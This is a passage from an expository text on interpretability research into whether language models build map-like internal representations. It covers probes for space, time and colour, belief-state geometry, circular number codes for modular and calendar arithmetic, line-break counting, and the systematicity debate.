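A high *R*² could still be misleading. Suppose the layer has a separate direction for each country and nothing else about location, like the one-hot code for ten cities. A probe could give each country's direction a weight equal to that country's latitude. It would put every French town in the middle of France, and its *R*² would be high, but the map would be in the probe's weights and not in the model. Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by leaving a whole country out of the probe's training. If the layer encoded only which country a place is in, the probe would have no way to locate the missing country.

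The last two columns of the table show the results. The error for a place is the fraction of other places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own prediction is, so random guessing gives 0.5. When Gurnee and Tegmark left out whole countries, the error more than doubled but stayed far below 0.5. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others, though not in the right position. They call this weak evidence for a real map, since a hierarchy of yes-or-no features for continents, regions and countries might produce the same result. The evidence is better for dates, because leaving out a whole century, decade or year made little difference.

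They also found individual units that follow these quantities. In the smallest Llama-2 model, one unit's activation has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Nobody trained that unit on dates, so the probe can't have created this ordering.

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* looked for a single direction for each quantity. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) describes a more flexible method and applies it to the smallest Llama-2 model, using much of the same data. The method looks for several smooth functions of the date, each of which can be read from the activations as a weighted sum. Together these functions trace out a manifold, here a curve along which the years from 1950 to 2020 lie in order. Such a curve can bend back so that distant years lie close together. The straight-line distances between activation patterns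 therefore need not match the intervals between dates, even when a probe recovers the dates well.

### Comparing two tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis tests distances directly. The table uses the first section's invented activation patterns for red, orange and blue, and invented figures for how different the colours look.

| Pair | Distance between patterns | Difference in appearance |
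|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 0.22 | 60 |
| Red and blue | 1.14 | 175 |
| Orange and blue | 1.07 | 200 |

The two columns use different units, so researchers often compare only their rankings. One measure, Kendall's *τ* (tau), is based on whether every two rows are in the same order in both columns. In both columns, red and orange are closer than red and blue, and closer than orange and blue, but the columns differ on which of the last two pairs is closer. With two agreements and one disagreement, *τ* = (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. Three distances are far too few in practice, because a random ranking of them would match perfectly one time in six.

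The method has no weights to train, so it can't memorise anything. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) used it in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* to compare colour words in three language models trained only on text (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA) with the colours themselves. They represented the colours in CIELAB, a system with axes for lightness, green to red, and blue to yellow, in which distances roughly match how different two colours look. In an earlier study, 51 English speakers had named 330 colour samples. Abdou and colleagues kept the 18 most common names and averaged the positions of the samples with each name. They then put each name into hundreds of sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and averaged the activations.

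The 18 colour names have 153 pairwise distances. In the best layers of BERT and ELECTRA, the correlation (*τ*) was about 0.25, and it was no longer significant when the colours were shuffled. The resemblance was therefore modest, and it came mostly from broad groups, with violet near purple and lavender and far from olive and grey, rather than from a consistent order within the groups. fastText, an older and much simpler method that gives each word one fixed vector, scored 0.23.

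Abdou and colleagues also trained a linear probe to predict CIELAB positions from activations, and its scores look much better. After subtracting the variance explained when the samples' colours were shuffled, they got best scores of 0.74 to 0.78 for BERT and ELECTRA. However, this result is probably weak evidence about how the words are arranged. The activation pattern for each colour sample was an average of the patterns for the words people had used for it, so all 330 patterns were mixtures of the same 18. A probe with about a thousand weights can assign each of the 18 words its typical colour wherever the words lie in activation space, and then predict the colour of a new green sample from the pattern for "green". Random patterns for the 18 words would probably have done nearly as well, and simple counts of which words occur near each other scored 0.70 to 0.72. This is the same problem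 as with the separate directions for countries, but here nobody tested for it by leaving out whole colour words.

### Easy features take up most of the space

Similarity analysis has a different weakness. It weights every direction in activation space equally, so the distances depend mainly on the properties that make the activations vary most. Those may not be the properties that matter most to the task.

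Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, showed this with small networks that gave two yes-or-no answers about a list of 32 ones and zeros. The easy answer was the value of one input, and the hard answer was whether the number of ones among four other inputs was odd. The networks learned to give both answers perfectly on new lists, and the output layer read each answer from the last hidden layer as a yes or no. The easy answer accounted for more than 50% of the variation in that hidden layer, and the hard one for only about 5%.

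Principal component analysis, a standard way to picture a layer, finds the directions along which the layer's activations vary most. When Lampinen and colleagues plotted the activations along the first two directions, they saw two clusters, one for each value of the easy answer, and almost no trace of the hard answer. Anyone who relied on the plot would have concluded that the network computed only the easy answer.

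The imbalance has two main causes. Networks learn easy features first, and whatever they learn first keeps a larger share of the layer. Networks can also compute a hard feature in more ways. To tell whether exactly one of X and Y is true, for example, a network can check that at least one is true and that they are not both true, or it can check separately for "X without Y" and "Y without X". These methods produce different hidden patterns. Lampinen and colleagues reduced the gap by teaching the hard feature first, and it disappeared when they also counted all the patterns that the hard feature could produce.

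In *Representation biases* (2025), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues report that in similarity analysis, a network trained on both an easy and a hard task looks very similar to one trained only on the easy task, and very different from one trained only on the hard task. In some cases, two networks trained on the same hard tasks look less like each other than like a network trained on easy ones. So the low scores for colour words don't show that colour is unimportant in BERT. The words also differ in how common they are and in their other meanings (an orange is a fruit and a violet is a flower), and these differences could account for most of the distances.

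Dujmović and colleagues warned that high scores can also mislead. One network might classify photographs by the shape of the object and another by the background. If all the animals are in fields and all the vehicles are on roads, both networks will place animals near each other and vehicles near each other. Their tables of distances could match closely, even though the second network would misclassify a photograph of a cow on a road.

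Probes are less sensitive to how much of a layer a feature occupies, because they can ignore the other directions. But they can also detect features that the network did not learn in training. Lampinen and colleagues could read the easy feature from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. Random weights scramble the input without destroying the information in it, and a probe can often undo the scrambling. A probe's score is therefore more informative when compared with its score on the same network before training.

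### The geometry of uncertainty

In the work on colours and places, researchers chose a domain and looked for a match in the network. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, instead used a theory of prediction to derive the shape the activations should have. They trained small transformers, the attention-based networks behind most current language models, on strings of letters or digits from an artificial source.

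Such a source, called a hidden Markov model, is always in one of a few hidden states. At each step it emits a symbol and moves to another state, with fixed probabilities. One simple source emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who sees only the digits has to work out where the source is in the cycle. The observer's belief state lists the probability of each hidden state, given the digits so far.

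| Digits seen | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random digit | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second row comes from multiplying each probability in the first row by the chance of seeing a 1 from that state. The fixed 0 never produces a 1, the fixed 1 always does, and the random digit does half the time, so the products are 0, 1/3 and 1/6. Dividing these by their total, 1/2, gives a probability of 2/3 that the digit was the fixed 1 and 1/3 that it was the random digit. The random digit comes next in the first case, and the fixed 0 in the second.

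Three probabilities that add up to 1 fix a point in a triangle, with certainty about one state at each corner. The points that an observer can reach form a definite shape, which for some sources is an intricate fractal. Shai and colleagues predicted that a trained transformer would contain this shape. They trained one on a source with three hidden states and fitted a linear probe from its 64 activations to the correct belief state. The probe's outputs formed the fractal, which emerged gradually during training and was still there when they fitted the probe on 20% of the data and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the probe put every point near the centre of the triangle. These checks make it very unlikely that the probe or the random starting weights produced the shape.

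However, for this source the belief state and the probabilities of the next letter carry the same information, so the network might have represented only its next prediction. The first and third rows of the table above give the same next prediction but different beliefs, which lead to different predictions later. A second source with many such cases had 36 belief states. Distances in the network's activations matched distances between belief states with an *R*² of 0.95, against 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions. This network evidently kept distinctions that made no difference to its next prediction. But Shai and colleagues found the whole arrangement only when they combined the activations of all the layers.

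They also mention a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand for the second source. It makes perfect predictions, but a linear probe does not find the belief geometry in it. This is a counterexample to O'Brien and Opie's idea that a network can succeed only by growing to resemble its domain, at least if resemblance means a match that a linear probe can find. Training seems to favour such a match even though the task does not require it.

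The stages of a trained network also do not all mirror the same thing. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports two fractals in transformers trained on the three-state source. The one in the final layer matches the belief states. The one just after attention, an intermediate step towards the belief states, has a markedly different shape because attention adds up contributions from earlier letters, with less weight on more distant ones.

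Ordinary language models are harder to test, because nobody knows the hidden states behind English text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts in large pretrained models. A group of features can form a triangle merely because each feature covers a different part of some range, even if no point represents a mixture of possibilities. Only one group passed both a prediction test and an intervention test. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) instead hid a known variable in natural-looking text, and the model tracked the belief state for that variable. It is still unclear whether this explains how models arrange concepts such as colours or dates.

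In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six existing language models a string of 20,000 letters from an artificial source that was probably not in their training data. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had up to nine billion weights. Across 40 sources, the probe on the best layer had an *R*² between 0.83 and 0.99.

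Those figures overstate the match. Balcells and colleagues also gave the models strings in which each letter was independent of the others or depended only on the one before. They then probed for the beliefs that the last 20 letters would justify if they had come from the original source. For three of the four families of sources, the fit was still surprisingly high, apparently because the activations carry enough information about recent letters for a probe to compute much of the belief state itself. But the original strings usually gave a better fit, and the gap was larger for the sources where the theory predicted it would be. This gap is better evidence of a match than the raw scores. Steering the activations towards another belief state also shifted the models' predictions towards those the new state implied.

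### Graphs described in the prompt

Language models can also develop a new arrangement of activations while reading a prompt, with no change to their weights. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a long random walk across the grid, written as a list in which each word was next to the previous one on the grid. The prompt never mentioned a grid. After enough words, the average activations for the 16 words formed a recognisable grid when Park and colleagues plotted them along the two directions of greatest variation. The same happened with rings and with a honeycomb of 30 words.

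The relation preserved here is being neighbours. To measure it, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy, the sum of the squared distances between the patterns of neighbouring words:

*E* = Σ |**h**ᵢ − **h**ⱼ|², over all neighbouring words *i* and *j*

The energy is low when neighbours lie close together. It would also be zero if all the words had the same pattern, but the plots ruled this out. As the prompt grew longer, the energy fell to its minimum, and soon afterwards the model became much better at predicting a valid next word. Park and colleagues took this to mean that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to make predictions.

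When researchers put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order, the usual Monday-to-Sunday ring still occupied the two main directions, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The same seven patterns therefore preserved both orders.

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) suggests that the grid is only a by-product. An induction circuit is a pair of attention mechanisms that repeats earlier sequences, so if "bird" followed "apple" before, the model predicts "bird" when "apple" comes up again. In a random walk, this always gives a valid next word without a map. The first part of the circuit copies information about the previous word into the pattern for the current one. Since the previous word is always a neighbour, each word's average pattern includes a little of its neighbours' patterns.

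A line of three words shows why this creates a map. Let A, B and C start with patterns **a**, **b** and **c**, which have length 1 and are all at right angles, so every pair is 1.41 apart. Now add to each word the average of its neighbours:

- A becomes **a** + **b**
- B becomes **b** + (**a** + **c**)/2
- C becomes **c** + **b**

A and C are still 1.41 apart, but B is now exactly halfway between them, 0.71 from each. One round of mixing has put three unrelated patterns on a straight line in the right order. Arditi did the same with 16 random patterns on a grid, and the plot showed a clear grid.

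Arditi also switched off attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Switching off the 32 that most strongly repeat earlier sequences lowered accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40, but the grid remained. Switching off the 32 that most strongly copy the previous word instead lowered accuracy to about 0.30, and the grid disappeared. The first result shows that the grid is not enough for good predictions. The second doesn't show whether the grid helps, because the copying heads also supply information that the repeating heads need. The copying heads also don't fully explain the grid, since they are active from the first words but the grid becomes visible only much later.

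In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) think that copying is only part of the explanation. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring, using the same 16 words, and report that the model's activations contained both layouts in separate directions. They argue that copying alone would have blended the two. But their measure of fit, where lower is better, rose from 0.785 with a short prompt to 0.828 with a long one, so it does not confirm that the layout improved.

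If the layout is a real map, a model should be able to use it for something other than continuing the walk. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), using four open models with 4 billion to 27 billion weights. They first confirmed that the layouts appear. Then they put the walk in the user's message and asked the model to give the next word in its reply, which put a few formatting symbols between the walk and the answer. The layout was at least as good as before, but the models were much worse at naming a valid next word.

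In a second test, the prompt continued with examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two steps below it on the grid. The models had to apply the rule to a new word. Their best accuracy was about 40%, on the smallest grid. When the prompt also listed every word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so the rule was not the main obstacle. The words' patterns were also less grid-like in the examples than in the walk. Lepori and colleagues call the layouts largely "inert", meaning a probe can read them but they play no causal part in the new task.

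They also gave the second test to four reasoning models from 2025 (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5), which write out intermediate steps before answering. These models did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models answered almost perfectly once they had the coordinates.

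## Do networks compute with the structure they mirror?

Suppose a network places the twelve months around a circle in its activation space, 30° apart, with January at 0° and February at 30°. November is then at 300°, and moving three months forward adds 90°. The total is 390°, which is one full turn plus 30°, so three months after November is February. This addition needs no special rule for the end of the year, because the circle leads back to its start.

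The network has coordinates rather than angles, but it can add angles by multiplying coordinates:

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b*

For 300° and 90°, the first line gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the second gives −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The point (0.87, 0.5) lies at 30°.

Another network could have the same circle without using it. Its later layers would contain a table with 144 entries, one for each pairing of a month with a number of months from 1 to 12, and the pattern for November would only select a row. A probe would find the circle in both networks. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares probing to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, even though the pond doesn't use it.

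Many interventions can't distinguish a network that computes with the relations among its internal states from one that looks up each answer in a table. If an experimenter replaces the pattern for November with the one for May, both networks will answer as if the question had been about May. This result shows that a network's answers depend on its individual states. If the network exploits its resemblance to the domain, its answers must also depend on the relations among those states. Showing this requires a result that a lookup table wouldn't produce, such as a single operation that works from every starting point.

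### Addition on a clock face

The most completely understood case is a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Each number was represented by a one-hot vector, which carries no information about how the numbers are related. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest, as a memorised table would. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

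By then, the network had arranged the numbers around several circles, and it combined them using the two formulas above. Each circle has a frequency *k*, and the number *n* lies at *k* × *n*/113 of a full turn. The network's score for a possible answer *c* is approximately a weighted sum of

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

over five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Every term is greatest when *c* is the correct answer. A single circle would be unreliable, because the nearest wrong answer is only about 3° away and would score 0.998 against 1. But the nearest wrong answer is different on each circle, so only the correct one scores highly on all five.

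The formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, performance fell to chance, and when they removed all the others, it improved slightly. The formula is much better evidence that relations matter than the removal is, because it describes how every answer depends on a sum of angles, including the answers for pairs that weren't in the network's training data. Removing the five frequencies doesn't show that relations matter, because it also deletes the information about which numbers were in the question.

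However, the circles mirror addition, not the closeness of numbers. Adding the same number always produces the same rotation, but on the circle with frequency 14, the number 1 is 45° away from 0, while 8 is only 3° away. A similarity analysis that compared distances on this circle with differences between numbers would have found little resemblance and could have missed the structure that the network uses.

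Circles also appear in networks other than transformers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses them in a two-layer network without attention. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings can lead to qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task.

### Circles for days and months

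In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched two language models trained on ordinary text, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, for structures with more than one dimension. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks each activation pattern into a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary, and then grouped similar items. Some of the groups formed circles, with the days of the week or the months of the year in order.

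They then tested whether models could do arithmetic with days and months, using prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right. GPT-2, which also has the circles, got only 8 and 10, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

To find out whether the better models used their circles, Engels and colleagues intervened on the activations for the starting day or month:

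1. They fitted a probe that located the circle within the five directions of greatest variation.
2. They replaced the model's position on the circle with the ideal position of a different day or month.
3. They set the rest of the activation pattern to its average over all the prompts, so that no other trace of the original day could affect the answer.

In the early layers, this shifted the models' outputs towards the answer for the new day almost as much as replacing the whole pattern did, so position on the circle is enough to specify the question's day to the later layers. But this test measures only sensitivity to single states, and the network with the table would also have passed it.

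Engels and colleagues also moved Mistral's activations to points inside and outside the circle, where they don't normally fall, and found that the answer depended on the angle. This is somewhat better evidence of a circular code. Still, a table with one row for each wedge of the circle would also respond to the angle, without doing any addition.

### How Llama adds months

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of one of these models, adds months the way it adds ordinary numbers rather than by moving around the circle of months. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February.

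The evidence comes from copying activations between prompts. Feucht and colleagues found a small set of directions that carry the result of the calculation. When they copied the activations along these directions from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to output "February". Copying from "six months after August" into an addition problem tended to produce 14, or sometimes 114. Counting both kinds of answer, the predicted sum appeared in more than 60% of these cases, and the model never output a month.

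This result rules out the circle of months as the place where the addition happens. Sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September, so they would share one position on that circle, but the model gave different numbers for them after copying. On questions where the model named the wrong month, such as which month is twenty months after October, copying still revealed in 63% of interventions that it had found the correct sum. The circle for the answer appeared reliably only in layers 22 to 25, several layers after the addition in layer 18.

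The model does use circles to add, but the circles represent numbers. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark argued in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) that language models arrange numbers on a helix and add by rotating it. The helix combines a line, along which position increases with the number, and circles that repeat at fixed intervals. In Llama, Feucht and colleagues found circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers. The table shows how 6 + 8 works on four of them.

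| Circle repeats every | Angle for 6 | Angle for 8 | Sum of the angles | Angle for 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 288° |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 504°, or 144° | 144° |
| 20 | 108° | 144° | 252° | 252° |

The numbers 4 and 14 have the same position on the circle with period 10, much as they have the same units digit, but they have different positions on the circle with period 20.

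According to Feucht and colleagues, earlier work on the geometry of numbers in large models, including Kantamneni and Tegmark's, had not shown how a model carries out the computation. They traced the computation to 28 units in layer 18, about 0.2% of the units in that part of the layer. Removing these units cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while keeping only these units left it at 86%. The units form groups, one for each circle, and each group's contributions add up to an arrow that points to the angle of the sum.

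When Feucht and colleagues switched off only the two units that deal with odd and even numbers, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers that were wrongly odd or even. A simple table of separate entries would give no reason to expect errors to fall on neighbours, so this is fairly good evidence that the arrangement of the answers matters.

The individual units look less like a rotation. One unit multiplies two signals. The first is strong when the starting number is a multiple of five, and the second is strong when the number to be added leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five. Such a unit resembles an entry in a small table, since there are only 25 possible pairs of remainders. The layer as a whole adds angles, but it may do so partly by looking up combinations, and at this scale the distinction between rotation and table lookup is no longer sharp.

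Feucht and colleagues also used probes trained on ordinary addition to set the circles to a chosen sum, and the model's answers about months, days and hours changed to match. They had to enlarge the circles to ten times their normal radius to get this effect, so the model probably has other sources of information about the sum.

These findings are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, who changed the activations for the starting month, before the addition. The model could use the circle there just to identify the month as August, then convert that into 8. August's position between July and September would then play no part in computing the sum, even though moving the pattern to another position changes the answer.

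### Between Monday and Tuesday

If the circle of days were a continuous map of the week, the points between Monday and Tuesday should also have a meaning. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested such points in Llama-3.1-8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026). They averaged the activations in layer 28 for each answer to questions like "What day is four days after Monday?" and drew a smooth curve through the seven averages. They then moved the activations from one day to another in small steps. When they followed the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. When they followed a straight line through the interior of the circle, the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and an unrelated word was sometimes the most likely answer.

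Wurgaft and colleagues also compared distances between activations with distances between the model's output probabilities. For months, distances along the curve correlated with distances between outputs at 0.89, while straight-line distances correlated at 0.53. For people's ages, the figures were 0.999 and 0.36. Curves of this kind also worked for the grids of unrelated words that models learn from a prompt. Moving along one dimension of the fitted surface shifted the predicted word along one dimension of the grid and had little effect on the other.

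But layer 28 is close to the end of a 32-layer model, where activations translate almost directly into output probabilities. A smooth path there may only show that the model is turning one answer into another. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) made the same kind of change in layer 2, but the model's behaviour hardly changed near each day and then switched quickly to the next, in seven steps. They also measured how strongly small changes in layer 2 affected layer 28, and found seven regions of low sensitivity, one around each day, extending outwards like the spokes of a wheel.

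They also looked for anything that the spaces between the days might represent, and tried three candidates:

- **Time of day.** Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" and "very late" move a day's activations slightly towards its neighbours. Gupta and colleagues found these shifts too, but they were at most 6.3°, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days, and phrases such as "notably dusty" produced shifts of similar size. Moving halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of when a train leaves by about a minute at most. An equally large change in a direction outside the circle moved it by one to two hours.
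- **Uncertainty.** In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations moved inwards along the spoke for one of the two days, not around the circle from one to the other.
- **Ordinary context.** In almost 50,000 excerpts from web pages, the preceding words generally shifted all seven days together and left their arrangement intact.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. An analog code can have steps, so the code could still be analog if the order of the states has an effect. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama adds days in the same way as months, so the order apparently has no effect in its arithmetic. Other tasks might depend on the order. Gupta and colleagues also point out that a concept with only seven values is especially likely to look discrete, and they have not yet tried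 the same tests on colours.

### Counting characters in a line of text

The best evidence that a large model computes with relations comes from the more mundane task of predicting where lines of text end. A language model has to do this because much of the internet text it is trained on has lines of limited width. It receives words and pieces of words as code numbers that don't indicate their length. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), first published by Anthropic in October 2025, investigates how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts the line endings.

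In the main example, lines are up to 50 characters wide and the current line has 42. The word "tin" would fit, but "aluminum" needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the line would have to break before it. The model therefore needs the number of characters in the current line, the width of earlier lines, the difference between the two, and the length of the next word.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages follow a twisting curve, rather like a helix, in order of count, and six directions account for 95% of the variation among them. A straight line would also preserve the order, but keeping 150 points clearly apart on it would require the largest activations to be enormous. A line would also make two lengths hard to compare, because attention multiplies its inputs, and the product of two lengths keeps growing as either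 one grows instead of peaking where they match. With a curve, the model can solve this comparison problem by rotating it.

Certain attention heads compare a vector from the current word, which encodes the current line's character count, with a vector from the end of an earlier line, which encodes that line's width. Initially, the direction for each count is only weakly aligned with the direction for the equal width, with a cosine of about 0.25. The head's learned matrices then align the direction for each count almost perfectly with the direction for a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends most strongly to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the width.

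A single head's output is ambiguous; one head, for example, produces similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. But several heads rotate the curve by different amounts, and their outputs add up to a new curve that represents the number of characters left. Near the end of the model, this number and the length of the next word vary along perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

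Several interventions support this account. Erasing the six directions for the character count made the model's predictions much worse where a line break came next, but had little effect elsewhere. Replacing the average pattern for 42 characters with the pattern for another count changed whether the model broke the line. A list of separate detectors could also explain both results, and Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that act rather like detectors, each active over a range of counts such as 35 to 55. They regard the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing, and the curve as the simpler one.

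The rotation is harder to replace with a list, because the attention heads respond to the difference between a count and a width, and one pair of matrices handles all the widths. The heads therefore operate on the relation between two vehicles, as Mallory requires for structural representation, and that relation corresponds to the one that determines whether a word fits.

The mechanism also let Gurnee and colleagues correctly predict errors. They noticed that some of the counting heads attend to "@@", a separator used in records of code changes. When they inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" example without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it as well as to the line break, and the model no longer predicted the break correctly. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive ones came mainly from code.

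### Improving the structure without correcting the answers

If a network succeeds because its states resemble its domain, making the resemblance closer should improve its performance. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, which had correctly answered 36.3% of a long list of questions about months, many of which went several times around the year. They added a small set of weights and trained them only to bring the number circles in layer 18 closer to perfect circles. The training never used the model's answers. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, slightly higher than the 71.9% from ordinary training on correct answers.

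A further test complicates this apparently strong evidence that success depends on the quality of the match. Todd and colleagues copied the improved positions on the circles into the original model, leaving everything else unchanged. Accuracy was 37.3%, almost no better than before. When they copied the 16 directions in which the trained and original models differed most, they recovered most of the improvement. Training the circles had evidently changed other things too, and the improvement depended on those changes.

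The result was similar for line breaks, which Llama also predicts with the help of a helix-like curve. Erasing the curve's three main directions greatly increased the model's errors, but erasing three random directions did not. The original model missed the correct position by 13.5 characters on average. Training only the curve reduced the average error to 7.3 characters, and ordinary training reduced it to 4.6. Copying only the improved curve into the original model reduced it just to 12.9.

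| Model | Average error (characters) | Fit to an ideal helix (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 | 0.69 |
| Trained on line breaks | 4.6 | 0.73 |
| Trained on the curve | 7.3 | 0.93 |

The model with the best curve was not the best at the task. It may have been impossible to improve the curve without improving the model's count of the characters, and the better count may also have reached later layers along other directions. The experiments therefore support the idea that the curve and the circles are part of the mechanism, but they don't show that success varies with how closely these structures match the domain.

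### Capital cities and Othello

Two other well-known experiments are weaker evidence for the map view, although both changed a model's behaviour. Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick (2024) studied how language models name capital cities. As Williams describes their work, they found that a model turns "Poland" into "Warsaw" by adding a particular vector to its activations in certain layers. They then added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, and this could turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu".

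The intervention often moved the right city higher in the model's ranking without changing the answer. In 37% of cases it had no effect, though it worked more often for some other tasks, such as putting verbs into the past tense.

One vector works for many countries, but this doesn't establish that the model places every capital at the same distance and direction from its country. Williams considers a mechanism of this kind, in which the model computes the offset from France to Paris and applies it to Poland, but calls the proposal speculative. The vector might instead cause later layers to look up each country's capital separately. The experiment shows that the model responds to the added vector, but not that it computes the offset between a country and its capital, which sensitivity to relations would require.

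The other experiment concerns the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a transformer on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Probes could recover from its activations whether each square was empty and, if not, which player's disc was on it. When the researchers edited the activations to change the disc on one square, the network switched to predicting moves that were legal on the edited board. Neel Nanda and other researchers later found that directions in activation space are enough to read the board.

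Editing the network's record of one square at a time gives good evidence that the network uses each record, and so is sensitive to single states. For the records to form a map of the board, the directions that stand for the squares would also have to be related in a way that mirrors the squares' positions. A move in Othello is legal if it traps a straight row of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, so the network has to use information about which squares are in line. That information could be entirely in the later weights, with 64 unrelated directions standing for the 64 squares. These edits can't distinguish such a network from one in which neighbouring squares have neighbouring directions and the later layers depend on that arrangement.

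## Do neural networks contain symbols after all?

If a network's directions for the 64 Othello squares were unrelated to one another, the network would be close to a symbol processor, because it would combine arbitrary tokens by rule. Some theorists have long argued that a network needs something like this to handle language or logic.

### The argument from systematicity

Fodor's theory is that people think in an inner language whose words can change places. It explains why people who can think that John loves Mary can generally also think that Mary loves John, a regularity philosophers call systematicity. It also explains productivity, the ability to understand an unlimited number of new sentences, because a finite stock of words can combine in endless ways.

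In 1988, Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn used systematicity to argue against neural networks as a theory of the mind. An engineer can train one network to handle both sentences and another to handle only the first, so the claim that the mind is a network doesn't explain why people always manage both. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, present the argument as a dilemma. Either networks fail to capture systematicity, or they capture it by implementing a symbol system. In the second case, the network would only be the machinery that runs the symbol system, and a theory of thought could leave it out.

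Researchers test the first half of the dilemma with artificial languages. For example, they train a network on sentences in which a certain word is always the subject, then test it on sentences in which that word is an object. Standard transformers are nearly perfect at putting familiar words into familiar structures, but they fail almost completely when the structure is new, for instance when phrases are nested more deeply than in training. Some of these failures seem to come from quirks in how the tests encode their answers, because transformers did much better once researchers removed the quirks.

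Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni (2023) trained a transformer on a long series of small made-up languages, so that it had to work out new rules from a few examples. The transformer matched people's accuracy and also made some of their characteristic mistakes. Critics replied that it fails on trivial variations of what it has learned. As Millière and Buckner point out, this dispute depends partly on whether the standard of comparison is an ideal symbol system, which is perfectly systematic, or people, who are not.

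### Smolensky's two levels

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky (1988) offers an alternative to both sides of the dilemma by describing a network at two levels. At the lower level, each unit stands for a feature finer than any concept we consciously use, and the units balance many soft numerical constraints at once. At the higher level, the result can look like hard rules applied one after another. But the network does not execute those rules, so its behaviour will typically depart from them in places, whereas a program that implements them would follow them exactly.

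The remaining problem is how a pattern of activations could represent a structured sentence. The simplest method is to give each word a vector and add the vectors, but the sum is the same in any order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation.

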